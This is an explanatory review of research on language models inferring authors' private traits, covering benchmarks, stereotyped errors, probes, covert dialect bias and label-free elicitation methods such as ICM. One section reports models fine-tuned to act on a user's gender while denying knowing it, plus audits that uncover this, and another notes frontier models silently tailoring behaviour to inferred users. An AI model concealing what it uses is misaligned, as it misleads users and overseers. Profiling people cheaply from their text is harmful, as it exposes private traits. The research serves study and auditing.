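*InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the newest AI models reveal private facts about users when writing on their behalf. The models answered routine messages, such as a hotel booking, for invented users whose stored records pointed to a health condition, a religion or money trouble. A second model read only the exchange and made three guesses at the secret. Under instructions to protect privacy, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol never named the secret in its replies, but in 25% of cases the second model could infer it from at least one of five replies, after a correction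 for lucky guesses. The figure was about 16% for Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. For example, a request for low-salt food suggested high blood pressure, and a request for a fridge to keep medicine in suggested diabetes. People who let an assistant write for them may therefore reveal things they would have left out.

Tests on real people are rarer, and *Beyond PII* (2025) still noted a lack of real-world datasets. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, partly addressed this lack by using complete ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Because the participants stated their own age, gender and country, the test had correct answers even for those who had left few clues in their chats.

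The researchers removed messages in which users stated such things as their age or gender, then gave the rest to Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They scored it with F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1:

| | Most common answer every time | Trained conventional classifier | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age, in four brackets | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

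Llama 3.3 hardly beat the conventional classifier on age. This weak result suggests that scoring only traits a reader could make out raised the earlier tests' results a lot. However, Llama 3.3 is far from the strongest model available, and it was scored on age brackets, whereas the Reddit study accepted any age within five years.

### Stereotypes and easy clues

Much of this accuracy could come from models repeating stereotypes that happen to fit most people, and from benchmark texts containing clues that anybody would notice, rather than from skilled inference.

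Strong clues inflate some scores. *Beyond the Name* (2026) tested whether open-weight models could infer a job applicant's ethnocultural group from a résumé with the identifying details removed. Every model got every case right when the remaining clues were strong. With the faintest clues, success rates ranged from 8.6% to 69% across models, so a test with only strong clues would have hidden large differences between them.

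GPT-4's accuracy on the Reddit data fell less as difficulty rose. On the five traits in the anonymization test, it scored 85% at the easiest of five difficulty levels and 84% at the fourth. Labels at the fourth level often depended on something a person would have to look up, such as a local drink, which favors a model trained on text about the drink. Accuracy fell to 69% at the hardest level, which had only 13 labels. The anonymizer cut accuracy by 41 percentage points at the easiest level and by one correct answer at the hardest.

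Stereotypes are the more serious problem. *DAIQ* (Panda, Patel and colleagues, 2025) asked 18 models to describe who wrote each of 212 neutral questions, such as what to know before going on a cruise. The sensible answer was that the question does not reveal this. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 4 nearly always guessed anyway, and most models' guesses leaned towards male, white, urban and well-educated people. GPT-5 almost always declined. The Reddit study could not have detected this problem because it scored only traits that had labels, so a groundless guess about any other trait did not affect the model's score.

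Zaman and Garimella found similar assumptions behind many of Llama's errors on real people. In 600 sampled explanations, the model inferred that authors were male from technical subjects, Western from technical skill, American from fluent English and young from up-to-date interests. It correctly identified 89% of the men but only 50% of the women, and labelled 165 of the 360 women as men. It correctly identified 53% of the Pakistanis and none of the 59 people aged 45 or over. When it named a country outside the four in the study, it chose the United States or Britain 113 times out of 124. The Portuguese language, an easy clue, explained much of its good score for Brazil.

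Style alone seems to lead models to the same kind of error. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three short exam answers and asked them to match each to one of three people of different ages. The 17-year-old had written the most formal answer. DeepSeek V4 attributed it to an adult in 90% of trials, and GPT-4o did so in 81%. Claude Fable 5 matched 94% of all the answers correctly and GPT-5.6 Sol matched 63%, but Grok 4.5, which is also recent, matched only 35%, when random guessing would get 33%.

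However, the list of three people helped the models a great deal. When Lee asked for an age without offering any options, even Claude Fable 5 got the teenager's age right, usually to within three years, in only 26% of trials. The models' stated confidence was not much help in telling right answers from wrong ones, and three of the six models were more confident when they were wrong. The study can show that the error happens but not how often, because it used only three texts, which also differed in content, and had no human readers for comparison. The writers' consent to research use is undocumented.

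Stereotypes can still be accurate on average. In another experiment, Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 a few facts from US census records and asked it for a missing one, such as a person's gender given their job, income and working hours. For gender, income and place of birth, it did almost as well as classifiers trained on about 100,000 records. A model that relies on stereotypes will tend to fail with people who are unusual for their group, as the blog classifiers do.

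But a model can't pick Melbourne out of thousands of cities from a stereotype. It needs a clue, such as the hook turn, and has to know what the clue means. The objection is therefore strongest for gender and age, where guessing from the typical person is often right, and weakest for location.

### Low cost or superhuman skill?

The Reddit study could not have shown that GPT-4 infers facts about people better than humans do, because humans supplied the answers it was scored against. The one hint that it might is that GPT-4 worked out, from the text alone, many of the 51 labels that the human readers could assign only by seeing the communities' names. But Staab and colleagues base their warning mainly on cost, and that argument holds even if a model is no better than an attentive person.

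Their two readers took 112 hours, which would cost about $2,250 at $20 an hour, or roughly $4.30 per person profiled. GPT-4 took 27.5 minutes and cost about $20, or roughly 4 cents per person. At those rates, profiling a million people would take human readers 215,000 hours and cost $4.3 million, compared with less than $40,000 for GPT-4. AutoProfiler costs more, about 59 cents per Twitter user, and takes about 30 seconds for each, but Du and colleagues estimate that a human would need about an hour for the same job.

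These figures leave out the cost of collecting the text and checking the answers, and they compare the model only with human readers. Once trained, a traditional classifier is probably cheaper than a language model, but it can predict only the trait it was trained on. Someone using a language model can switch from gender to income just by changing the question.

The time and money a model saves matter most to those who want to profile many people, such as advertisers, fraudsters or a government looking for dissidents. They matter much less to a stalker, who can easily spend an hour on one person. A model can help a stalker without being superhuman, because it only has to supply knowledge the stalker lacks. For example, a stalker in Oslo may never have heard of a hook turn or of Mexico City's number plate rules, and with a model no longer needs to have.

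Wrong guesses are just as cheap to produce. If a model is right about 95% of a million people, 50,000 still have a false entry beside their names. An advertiser can ignore these errors, but anyone who needs to know which entries are false has to pay people to read the profiles, at roughly what it cost before language models.

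## What models encode about an author without being asked

Most people who write to a chatbot ask about something other than themselves, such as a holiday or a sore back. A model may still pick up clues about who they are, and its answers may depend on them, even if nobody asks it to describe the writer. To say that it "knows the author's gender" can then mean three different things:

| Claim | Test |
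|---|---|
| The trait is encoded | Can a simple classifier read it from the model's activations? |
| The trait is used | Do the answers change with the trait when the request stays the same? |
| The trait is reportable | Does the model name it when asked? |

Suppose a woman mentions that she is pregnant while asking how to descale a kettle. A classifier could probably find her gender encoded in the model's activations, and the model could name it if she asked, but its advice to use vinegar would not depend on her gender.

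A model can also encode a trait without being able to report it. In *Represented but misread* (2026), probes could tell from models' activations whether a human or an AI had written a text, but the models' own answers did not reflect this information, and several models leaned towards the wrong answer. Models can also report a trait they have not encoded. For example, the models that Panda and colleagues tested often reported a male author for a neutral question. Unlike reporting a trait, using it does require encoding it, because a model's answers cannot differ between authors unless something inside the model differs too, though a particular probe may miss that difference.

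### How a linear probe works

As a model processes text, each of its layers represents each word, or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers. In Meta's Llama-2-Chat 13B, the list has 5,120 numbers. To build a gender probe, a researcher runs labelled conversations through the model, saves one list from each, and fits a weight for every position in the list. The model itself does not change. For a new conversation, the probe calculates:

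probability of "female" = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

The x's are the activations, the w's are the weights, and σ turns any sum into a number between 0 and 1. For example, made-up activations of 1.0, 0.4 and −0.6 with weights of 2, −1 and 0.5 give a sum of 1.3 and a probability of 79%. For a trait with more than two groups, the researcher can fit one probe per group and choose the group whose probe scores highest.

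Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, found that ordinary text classifiers encoded the demographic traits of the people who wrote the texts. They then trained the classifiers to remove these traits until an opposing classifier could detect them no better than chance, but a newly trained classifier still recovered much of the information.

### The dashboard study

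Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, applied probes to Llama-2-Chat 13B. They could not find enough real chats labelled with user demographics, so they used GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat to generate 13,900 conversations in which the user had an assigned age, gender, education or socioeconomic status.

The researchers trained two kinds of probe on the model's activations. For the "reading" probe, they first added an unfinished sentence about the user's trait, which comes close to asking. The "control" probe used activations from the end of the user's last message, so it better tests what a model encodes unasked. It was only slightly less accurate than the reading probe.

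The researchers also altered the internal value. While the model wrote its answer, they added a multiple of a probe's weights to the activations in ten of its layers, pushing them towards one group or another. They did this for 30 questions per trait, then had GPT-4 match the two answers to the two kinds of user, such as a teenager and a pensioner. Random guessing would be right about half the time.

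| Trait | Groups | Reading probe accuracy | Control probe accuracy | Answers matched, reading probe | Answers matched, control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 4 | 98% | 96% | 90% | 100% |
| Gender | 2 | 94% | 91% | 80% | 93% |
| Education | 3 | 96% | 93% | 87% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 3 | 97% | 95% | 93% | 97% |

Some of the changes affected the information in the answer as well as its tone. When asked about transport to Hawaii, the model first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the user's status was set to low, it said there were no direct flights.

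Nineteen people then chatted with the model while a dashboard displayed the probes' readings. After six turns, the readings for age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average, well below the scores on invented chats. Over all turns, they were right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%), but the group was small and mostly students and researchers, so these results can't establish how large that difference is in general. The dashboard showed one man as female while the model kept suggesting dresses to him, so the reading matched how the model was treating him even though it was wrong about his gender.

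### Dialect and covert prejudice

The clearest evidence that models use information they do not report comes from *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave 12 models tweets in African American English and in standardized American English. In one version of the test, the tweets came in pairs with the same meaning. Without mentioning race, the researchers measured how likely each model was to follow a tweet with a given description of its author, such as "intelligent" or "lazy".

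The researchers also asked the models about African Americans openly. According to the study's preprint, GPT-4's five strongest associations were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant" when it was asked openly, but "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant" when it was shown text in African American English. The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. In mock trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had written, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in the dialect and 62.1% of the others. When the defendant was guilty of murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases for those who wrote in the dialect and 22.8% for the others.

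Training with human feedback made GPT-3.5's open statements about African Americans more favourable than those of its predecessor, GPT-3, but had no clear effect on its covert associations. A developer who tested only the open statements would therefore have thought bias was decreasing.

Later work suggests that the prejudice is widespread. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) found covert dialect bias in ten models from Western, East Asian, Middle Eastern and European developers. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that the bias grew when a model judged two tweets together. Naming the dialect increased the bias further, contrary to earlier findings.

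These studies do not prove that the models first infer an author's race and then act on it, though the verdict is the same for the person on trial either way. Hofmann and colleagues never asked the models who had written a tweet, so the models might have reacted directly to words like "finna". They also tested Appalachian English and deliberately garbled text, and concluded that a general bias against dialects or errors could not explain the results.

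### Models trained to deny what they use

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact about the user while denying that they knew it. They fine-tuned two versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B on 500 questions for which the best answer depends on the user's gender, such as how much iron to eat. One version always answered as if the user was female, and the other as if the user was male. Further examples taught both versions to deny knowing the user's gender. On new questions, the versions picked the answer for the gender they were trained on about as well as an ordinary Gemma that had been told the user's gender.

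A smaller model then acted as an auditor and tried to guess the gender. These were its success rates:

| What the auditor had | Ordinary chats | Direct questions about gender |
|---|---|---|
| The chat alone | 52% | 50% |
| Descriptions of active internal features | 85% | 87% |
| Best method using only text in and out | not tested | 98% |

The internal features came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many smaller patterns that researchers can describe in words. With features from the original Gemma, the auditor scored 50% on ordinary chats, so the information came from the fine-tuning. But the result depends heavily on how researchers use the tool. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) got only 58% with sparse autoencoders on a hidden-gender test.

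The text-only methods did best, and an outsider can use them without access to the model's weights, so it is risky to rely on a model's denials. However, the hidden gender was the same for every user. The experiment shows that a model can act on a trait while denying any knowledge of it, but leaves open how often ordinary training has this effect.

Ordinary chat models show something similar. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) simulated users who did not state their traits but asked about things stereotypically linked to a group, such as miso soup. After six such questions, a probe on Gemma 2 classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% after neutral questions. On Llama 3.1, the figures were 24.6% and zero. When users asked directly about their own traits, none of the three models tested named the stereotyped group more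 than 2% of the time. Yet when one simulated user asked for a story about a festival from "my culture", Llama 3.1 wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

These models encode a guess about the author, which can override what the author has stated. When users stated their gender and then discussed topics stereotypically associated with another gender, the probe on Llama 3.1 gave the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of cases.

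### Is the trait in the model or in the probe?

All of these readings share a problem because probes learn from labels. The 5,120 numbers preserve much of what the user wrote, so a probe could learn by itself that people who mention their prostate are usually men. Its accuracy would then show that the text reveals gender, as the blog classifiers had already shown in 2006, but not that the model has any concept of gender.

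Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on random labels, which it can only learn by itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such methods, gives the resulting measure:

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

A probe that scores 90% on real labels and 85% on random ones has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its accuracy probably comes mostly from what the probe itself learned, not from what the model encodes. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks at similar accuracy on one grammatical task, which is a good reason to keep probes simple. In *Represented but misread*, accuracy fell to chance with shuffled labels.

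But the check can mislead. A control task for grammar assigns each distinct word a random label, so a model that encodes which word it is reading already has part of what is needed to predict the labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that scored 74% on such random labels and so looked unselective, although the paper's other tests suggested that it was selective.

Random labels also do nothing about real clues in the text. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore compared the dashboard study's probes with a classifier that used only short sequences of words and letters from the same conversations, and no language model at all. It scored 98% on age, 92% on gender, 97% on education and 96% on socioeconomic status. The reading probes did no better than this within the margin of error, and every control probe did slightly worse. Garg expresses a probe's score as a share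 of the room left above the simple classifier:

share recovered = (probe − simple classifier) ÷ (ceiling − simple classifier)

The reading probe for gender scored 94%, and the simple classifier scored 92%. If the ceiling is 100%, the probe closes a quarter of the remaining gap, but the gap is so small that this figure means little. Some other probes beat the simple classifier easily. One that was trained to separate true from false statements about numbers scored 97% when tried on translations, while the simple classifier scored 49%. The gender result is therefore uninformative largely because the models had written the invented chats to display the trait. Garg points out that the probe's accuracy cannot establish that Llama-2-Chat has an internal picture of its user, but doesn't rule it out either.

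Neplenbroek's probes are less open to this objection. They were trained only on introductions in which users either stated a trait or gave no information, so the training labels never linked miso soup to Asian users, and that link must have come from the model. But probes of this type may work poorly in natural conversation. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, trained probes on stated cues in three newer open-weight models. These probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on similar text but only about 0.4 on real chats, where probes trained on real chats scored about 0.7. All these scores measure agreement with the model's own multiple-choice guesses about the user, not accuracy about the actual person.

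Results for real people's traits are modest. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), probes on Gemma and Llama beat simple baselines only in some of the later layers. When asked directly, Kimi K2.6, a much stronger model, scored 58.6 for gender, compared with 49.8 for always giving the most common answer. It did slightly worse than that baseline on age.

Interventions offer stronger evidence than probe accuracy, because changing a pattern that only the probe uses should not affect the model's answers. They also need controls, since almost any disturbance changes some answers. Holmov and colleagues' interventions changed the trait that Llama 3.1 assigned to a user in 78% of trials, compared with 13% for random interventions of the same size. On Qwen3, random interventions succeeded 27% of the time. The targeted interventions on Llama also changed an average of 37% of the answers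 about other traits.

A successful push shows that the model can respond to a trait, but not that it normally does. The converse test removes the trait to see whether its effects disappear. Neplenbroek and colleagues tried to push their models towards "no information" about the user, but the stereotyped group generally appeared even more often in the answers to indirect questions. The direction they pushed in may have been wrong, or the models may store the guess in several places. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) studies the same question using directions drawn from naturally occurring cues instead of labelled probes.

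It matters little to someone profiling authors whether a probe or the model makes the inference. A probe helps mainly when labels are scarce or the text is missing, because anyone with the text and enough labels can train a classifier on the text directly. Contrast-Consistent Search, for example, trains a probe with no labels. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) describes a method that works without the text. Using only a small sample of a Qwen model's internal state, it estimated the ages of SynthPAI's 300 invented authors with an average error of 6.6 years, compared with 11.3 years for always guessing the median age.

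The models that most people use are harder to examine. Chen, Neplenbroek and Holmov all worked with open-weight models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, but only the providers of ChatGPT and Claude can probe those systems, and they could do so to profile their own users. Holmov and colleagues cite a finding by the research organisation Transluce that frontier models change their behaviour according to who they infer the user is, and rarely mention it.

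## Bringing out an ability without labels

Blog classifiers and most probes learn from labels, but nobody has collected labels for many traits. Since 2022, researchers have developed methods that draw an ability out of a language model without labels. These methods assume that the model has already learned the concept, and they look for answers that are consistent with each other. For example, if one post is more likely than another to be by a man, the reverse can't also be true. The features that make one post read like a man's should also help to predict the gender of other authors.

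If this works on authors, someone with a set of anonymous posts and a suitable model could sort the writers by a trait without already knowing that trait for any of them. The main test so far used gender as the trait, and a second team that repeated it got quite different numbers.

### Contrast-Consistent Search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced an early label-free method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. It takes a yes-or-no question, such as whether a woman wrote a certain post, and gives the model two versions, one answered "Yes" and the other "No". A linear probe reads the model's activations and gives each version a probability of being true. An ordinary probe would learn its weights from labels. CCS instead searches for the weights that make this loss as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

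loss = (p_yes − (1 − p_no))² + (the smaller of p_yes and p_no)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would also meet this condition, so the second term penalises probabilities near 0.5. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.01.

But 0.1 and 0.9 also give 0.01, so CCS can split posts into two groups without showing which group is the women's. Burns and colleagues scored their probes both ways round and reported the higher accuracy. They also suggested a way to work out which group is which without labels. If a statement from each group is joined with "and", the result must be false, because one half is false, so the group the probe puts it in is the false one. *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* (Bashkansky, 2023) used this kind of logic to make CCS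 fully unsupervised. Someone who knows the gender of a few authors hardly needs it, though. If a probe classifies 80% of people correctly, a majority vote over nine known authors correctly identifies which group is which 98% of the time.

CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten sets of questions unrelated to authorship. Plain prompting averaged 67.2%, after a correction for models that favour one answer, and a probe trained on labels averaged 83.7%. CCS closed only about a quarter of the gap between prompting and the trained probe. It also needs access to the model's activations.

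### Internal Coherence Maximization

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) uses the model's predictions instead of its activations. Wen and colleagues gave a base model pairs of blog posts, each with a claim that a man was more likely to have written the first post than the second. The task was to label each claim true or false. ICM gives the whole set of labels a single score, which has two parts.

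The first part, mutual predictability, measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others. The method puts every other claim and its label into the prompt, asks the model for the probability of the label it left out, and adds up the logarithms:

P = sum over all items of ln(probability of this label, given all the other labelled items)

If the labels follow a pattern the model recognises, such as the author's gender, it can pick up the pattern from the other examples, and P will be close to zero. Random labels are hard to predict, which makes P strongly negative.

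The second part, I, counts contradictions. Two claims contradict each other if one says that post A is more likely to be a man's than post B, the other says the reverse, and both have the label "true". The same goes if both have the label "false", since one of the two must be right. The formula goes through the items in both orders, so each contradictory pair adds 2. The full score is:

U = α × P − I

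The weight α is usually 50. Wen and colleagues sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30 when the search was too slow.

Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, since even 100 items with two labels each have more than 10³⁰ combinations. ICM builds a set gradually instead:

1. It picks about eight items and labels them at random.
2. It chooses another item, strongly favouring unlabelled ones that have a logical link to an item already in the set, and gives it whichever label the model finds likelier in view of the rest.
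3. It looks for contradictions. For each one, it tries the consistent ways to label the two items and picks the one with the highest U.
4. It compares U before and after. If U has risen, it keeps the change. If U has fallen, it keeps the change only with a certain probability.
5. It goes back to the second step. It can return to items it has already labelled, so it can correct early mistakes.

Starting with eight examples is a compromise. With no examples, the model lacks the context to understand the task and does little better than chance. If every item starts with a random label, the search often gets stuck. When Wen and colleagues started with labels that were all wrong, accuracy fell only moderately.

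The fourth step borrows from simulated annealing, a search technique. If a change lowers U by d, ICM keeps it with probability e^(−d/T). The "temperature" T starts at 10 and falls during the search, so ICM accepts such changes early, when they may lead to a better result, and rarely later.

Even a good label can lower U. If the model gives a new label a probability of 0.9 and the other labels stay as predictable as before, U falls by 5.3 (50 × ln 0.9 ≈ −5.3). ICM would keep this label 59% of the time at the first step but only about 3% of the time at the 256th. Late in the search, a new label therefore has a good chance of being kept only if it makes the others more predictable, and a large α can make ICM reject many labels in a row.

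### Why the score is not enough

A small invented case shows what the score rewards and where it goes wrong. A man wrote posts A and C, and a woman wrote B and D. There are four claims: that A is likelier to be a man's than B, that B is likelier than A, that C is likelier than D, and that D is likelier than C. Here are three ways to label them, with made-up probabilities and α at 50:

| Labels | Probability of each label, given the others | α × P | I | U |
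|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent: true, false, true, false | 0.8 | −44.6 | 0 | −44.6 |
| Mixed: true, false, false, true | 0.4 | −183.3 | 0 | −183.3 |
| Identical: true, true, true, true | 0.9 | −21.1 | 4 | −25.1 |

The coherent labels easily outscore the mixed ones, as they should, but the identical labels score highest even though they are useless. After three examples labelled "true", a language model will readily predict a fourth, whatever the claims are about. The penalty of 4 is too small to offset this, because at this α one counted contradiction lowers the score only as much as a drop of about 2% in the probability of a single label, for example from 0.90 to 0.88. The coherent labels would score highest only if α were below about 8.5.

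This is why ICM also repairs contradictions directly. Wen and colleagues found that relying on the score left many in place. Without any consistency rules, the search rarely ended in identical labels on the common misconceptions, but nearly always did on Alpaca, a set of paired chatbot answers that people had ranked for helpfulness. Even with repair, a set of identical labels could remain, because the published procedure makes a repair only if it raises U. Repair probably works because it deals with contradictions as they come in, before such a set can form.

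The table omits a fourth option (false, true, false, true), which is as consistent as the coherent labels but wrong about every post. CCS cannot distinguish the two. ICM uses the wording of the claim, and a base model that has learned what "written by a man" means should assign the correct labels a higher probability.

### The author-gender test

Wen and colleagues paired blog posts by men with posts by women, all from the 2006 blog corpus. They chose this task as an example of one that models do much better than people. They hired five native speakers with long experience of reading and writing, who correctly identified the man's post 60% of the time. This figure is based on only 100 test examples, so it could be off by about ten points.

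A Llama base model did far better:

| Source of the labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Golden labels from the corpus | 80.5% |
| ICM, with no labels | 79.7% |
| GPT-4o, by majority vote over ten answers | 77.0% |

ICM scored within a point of the golden labels and higher than labels from GPT-4o, a fully post-trained assistant. The researchers' initial guesses were random, and the human annotators' labels were too inaccurate to help much, since only 53.8% were right on the examples meant for the prompt. The plain prompt scored roughly 65%, so the elicitation gap appeared to be about 15 points.

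An accuracy of 80% on pairs is less impressive than it sounds, because it is easier to tell which of two posts a man wrote than to tell whether a man wrote a single post. If a model's scores for men's and women's posts follow two bell curves of the same width, 80% on pairs corresponds to about 72% on single posts. But each post is short, and the 2006 classifier had far more text by each blogger.

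### A second look at the numbers

In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues published *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, a re-examination of ICM. They tested the parts of the method separately on the same data to find out which ones produced its results.

The simplest part is bootstrapping. The model first labels some items with a plain prompt. The researchers put eight of these guesses into a new prompt as examples, half of them "true" and half "false", and the model labels a fresh batch. Up to 128 of the newly labeled items then become the examples in a longer prompt. Nobody checks whether the guesses are right. In one variant, the examples come only from the model's most confident guesses. In another, the researchers enforce consistency after each round by marking the more likely of two opposite claims "true" and the other "false".

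These were the approximate results for gender:

| | Wen and colleagues | Shrivastava and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 65% | 75% |
| Golden examples in the prompt | 80% | 78% |
| Best label-free method | 80%, with ICM | Level with golden examples, with bootstrapping |
| Elicitation gap | 15 points | 3 points |

One round of bootstrapping was enough to match the golden examples. Randomly labelled examples helped on the other tasks, but with them the model was clearly worse at inferring the author's gender than with a plain prompt.

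So the ability was easier to bring out than ICM had suggested, but there was also much less of it to bring out. About ten of the original 15 points came from a weaker result with the plain prompt, and another two from a stronger result with golden labels. Shrivastava and colleagues are not sure why their plain prompt did so much better, but they suspect the format, because the original prompts ended with a space. Llama normally attaches a space to the beginning of the next word, so after a stray space it is likely to produce a number. Given "The capital of France is" followed by a space, it continued with a distance in kilometres rather than "Paris". Removing the space helped plain prompts only slightly on the other tasks, so the space may not explain all ten points.

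METR calls a flaw like this a spurious bottleneck, and it had looked like hidden ability. Even without ICM, a well-made plain prompt brought out most of what the model could tell about a blogger's gender.

The team also tried to repeat ICM itself, using the original code and settings that Wen and colleagues confirmed. On gender, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 65% and then fell to about 60%. On Alpaca, it reached about 75% and then fell to 46%, which is worse than guessing. Other researchers told the team they had had similar problems. Stopping at the peak would have preserved the higher accuracy, but the peak can't be identified without correct labels.

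### ICM on other questions

One failed rerun doesn't show that ICM never works. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, ran it on six base models with nearly the same settings, including an α of 50 and eight starting labels. Their task was close to the reverse of attribute inference. They gave the model a group, and it had to infer the group's opinions, such as how most Brazilians or most Republicans would answer a survey question. They then gave ICM's answers to a chat model as examples, and it predicted the group's answers to new questions.

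The largest Llama model reached 71.7% accuracy on questions about 13 countries with ICM's examples, compared with 71.2% with golden examples. For three American political groups, the figures were 81.9% and 81.0%. On the country questions, most smaller models recovered only half to two-thirds of the gain from golden examples, and the smallest, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, did worse than a plain prompt on three of the four tasks. One of the three researchers, Shi Feng, also worked on the original ICM paper, so this is not a fully independent replication. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei have since applied ICM to moral judgements in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, and report better results than with pretrained models or chatbots alone.

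Mahbub and colleagues also tested whether it matters that the labels fit together. They altered ICM's labels at random until they had a set that was just as accurate but less coherent. Accuracy on new questions fell by about eight points on both surveys. On the country questions, the model then did no better than with a plain prompt. Wen and colleagues had seen the same effect on their tasks.

This seems to conflict with the re-examination, in which simple methods did about as well without calculating mutual predictability. But bootstrapping also produces coherent labels, because the model takes earlier labels into account when choosing each new one. The most likely explanation is that coherence matters, but ICM's slow search is an inefficient way to get it.

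### Where the information comes from

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* that a method can improve a model's answers without labels because the information is already in the pretrained model. They argue that bootstrapping and ICM both search for the set of answers to which the model gives the highest probability as a whole. This set can differ from the one you get by taking the most probable answer to each question separately.

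In their example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and chips. The other 70% use mustard or something else on burgers and ketchup or something else on chips, with 17.5% choosing each of the four combinations. A model asked only about burgers should answer mustard, which has a probability of 35% against mayonnaise's 30%. A model asked only about chips should answer ketchup for the same reason. But mustard with ketchup has a joint probability of only 17.5%, while mayonnaise with mayonnaise has 30%, so a model that considers both questions together should answer mayonnaise to both.

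Qiu and colleagues define coherence as the sum of the answers' log probabilities, each given the answers before it. ICM's measure is the same except that each probability is given all the other answers, before and after. This difference makes ICM need more computation, and the researchers say it is why ICM suits only questions with a few possible answers. ICM therefore suits inferring gender in a two-way comparison, but not naming the writer's city or occupation. Simple bootstrapping doesn't have this limit, so it would suit most of the traits that Staab and colleagues studied in 2023 better, though no experiment described here tests it on them.

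The theory also predicts that such methods can fail when the model's assumptions about the world are wrong, because its guarantee depends on them. A model that associates engineering with men, for example, can produce labels for women who write about engineering that are coherent and confident but wrong. Bootstrapping would then give the model those errors as examples. Unlike random mistakes in human labels, which tend to cancel out, these errors would all be biased in the same direction.

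A search for coherence also cannot add what the model never learned. When Shrivastava and colleagues trained models on about 30,000 examples instead of about 2,000, using mathematics problems and the Alpaca answers, training on golden labels gained about another ten points. Most of the label-free methods gained nothing, and some fell almost to chance. The researchers suggest that the larger runs taught the models something new, rather than only eliciting what they already knew. They did not try this with gender, but the blog corpus has far more than 30,000 examples, so 78% or 80% is probably not the most that a model could learn from labelled blogs.

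### Hours or minutes

ICM is slow because it has to check every label against all the others each time it considers a new one. With k items in the set, one check takes k runs of the model. To label n items, ICM therefore needs at least this many runs:

1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1) ÷ 2

For 256 items, that is about 33,000 runs if ICM considers each item once. Wen and colleagues found that it took two to four tries per item on average, so the total is closer to 65,000 to 130,000. For 1,000 items, the minimum is half a million. Each run also gets longer, because the prompt must hold all the other labelled items. Bootstrapping needs only one run per item in each round, so doubling the number of items doubles the time instead of quadrupling it.

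| Method | Items | Growth in model runs | Reported time, Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICM | 256 | Quadratic | Hours, on four high-end processors |
| Bootstrapping, up to 128 examples | 1,000 | Linear | About 40 minutes |
| Bootstrapping, up to 32 examples | 1,000 | Linear | A few minutes |

Mahbub and colleagues also needed four to six hours for each ICM run. If a processor of this kind rents for $3 an hour, using four of them for 40 minutes costs about $8, or less than a cent per item. This is even less than GPT-4 cost per person in the Reddit study, although comparing two blog posts is a much smaller job than compiling a full profile.

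In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary of their work, Wen, Ankner and colleagues warn that ICM also doesn't work with long inputs, since many examples have to fit into one prompt. That would be a problem for anyone who wanted to label authors by their whole posting history. The revised ICM paper describes a version that avoids this limit. The model labels everything with a plain prompt, and the researchers divide the items into several parts. For each part, they fine-tune a copy of the model on the labels of the other parts and use it to relabel that part, then resolve contradictions in favour of the most confident label. This version drops the annealed search and looks a lot like bootstrapping with consistency.

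All of this can run on an open-weight base model and rented hardware, out of any provider's sight.

### Inference or memory?

The blog corpus has been public since 2006 and records every author's gender. If Llama's training text included a copy, the model may have partly memorized who wrote the test posts. ICM and bootstrapping could both bring out memorized information just as they bring out an ability to infer, but that information wouldn't help with new posts.

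Wen and colleagues could not inspect Llama's training text, and in an appendix they discuss whether the test data had leaked into it. They point out that the base models did little better than chance with plain prompts on three tasks, that they had reformatted two of the datasets, and that other research found serious leakage in Qwen models but not in Llama. They also note that one experiment, with a Claude model, used private data that was not in the model's training text.

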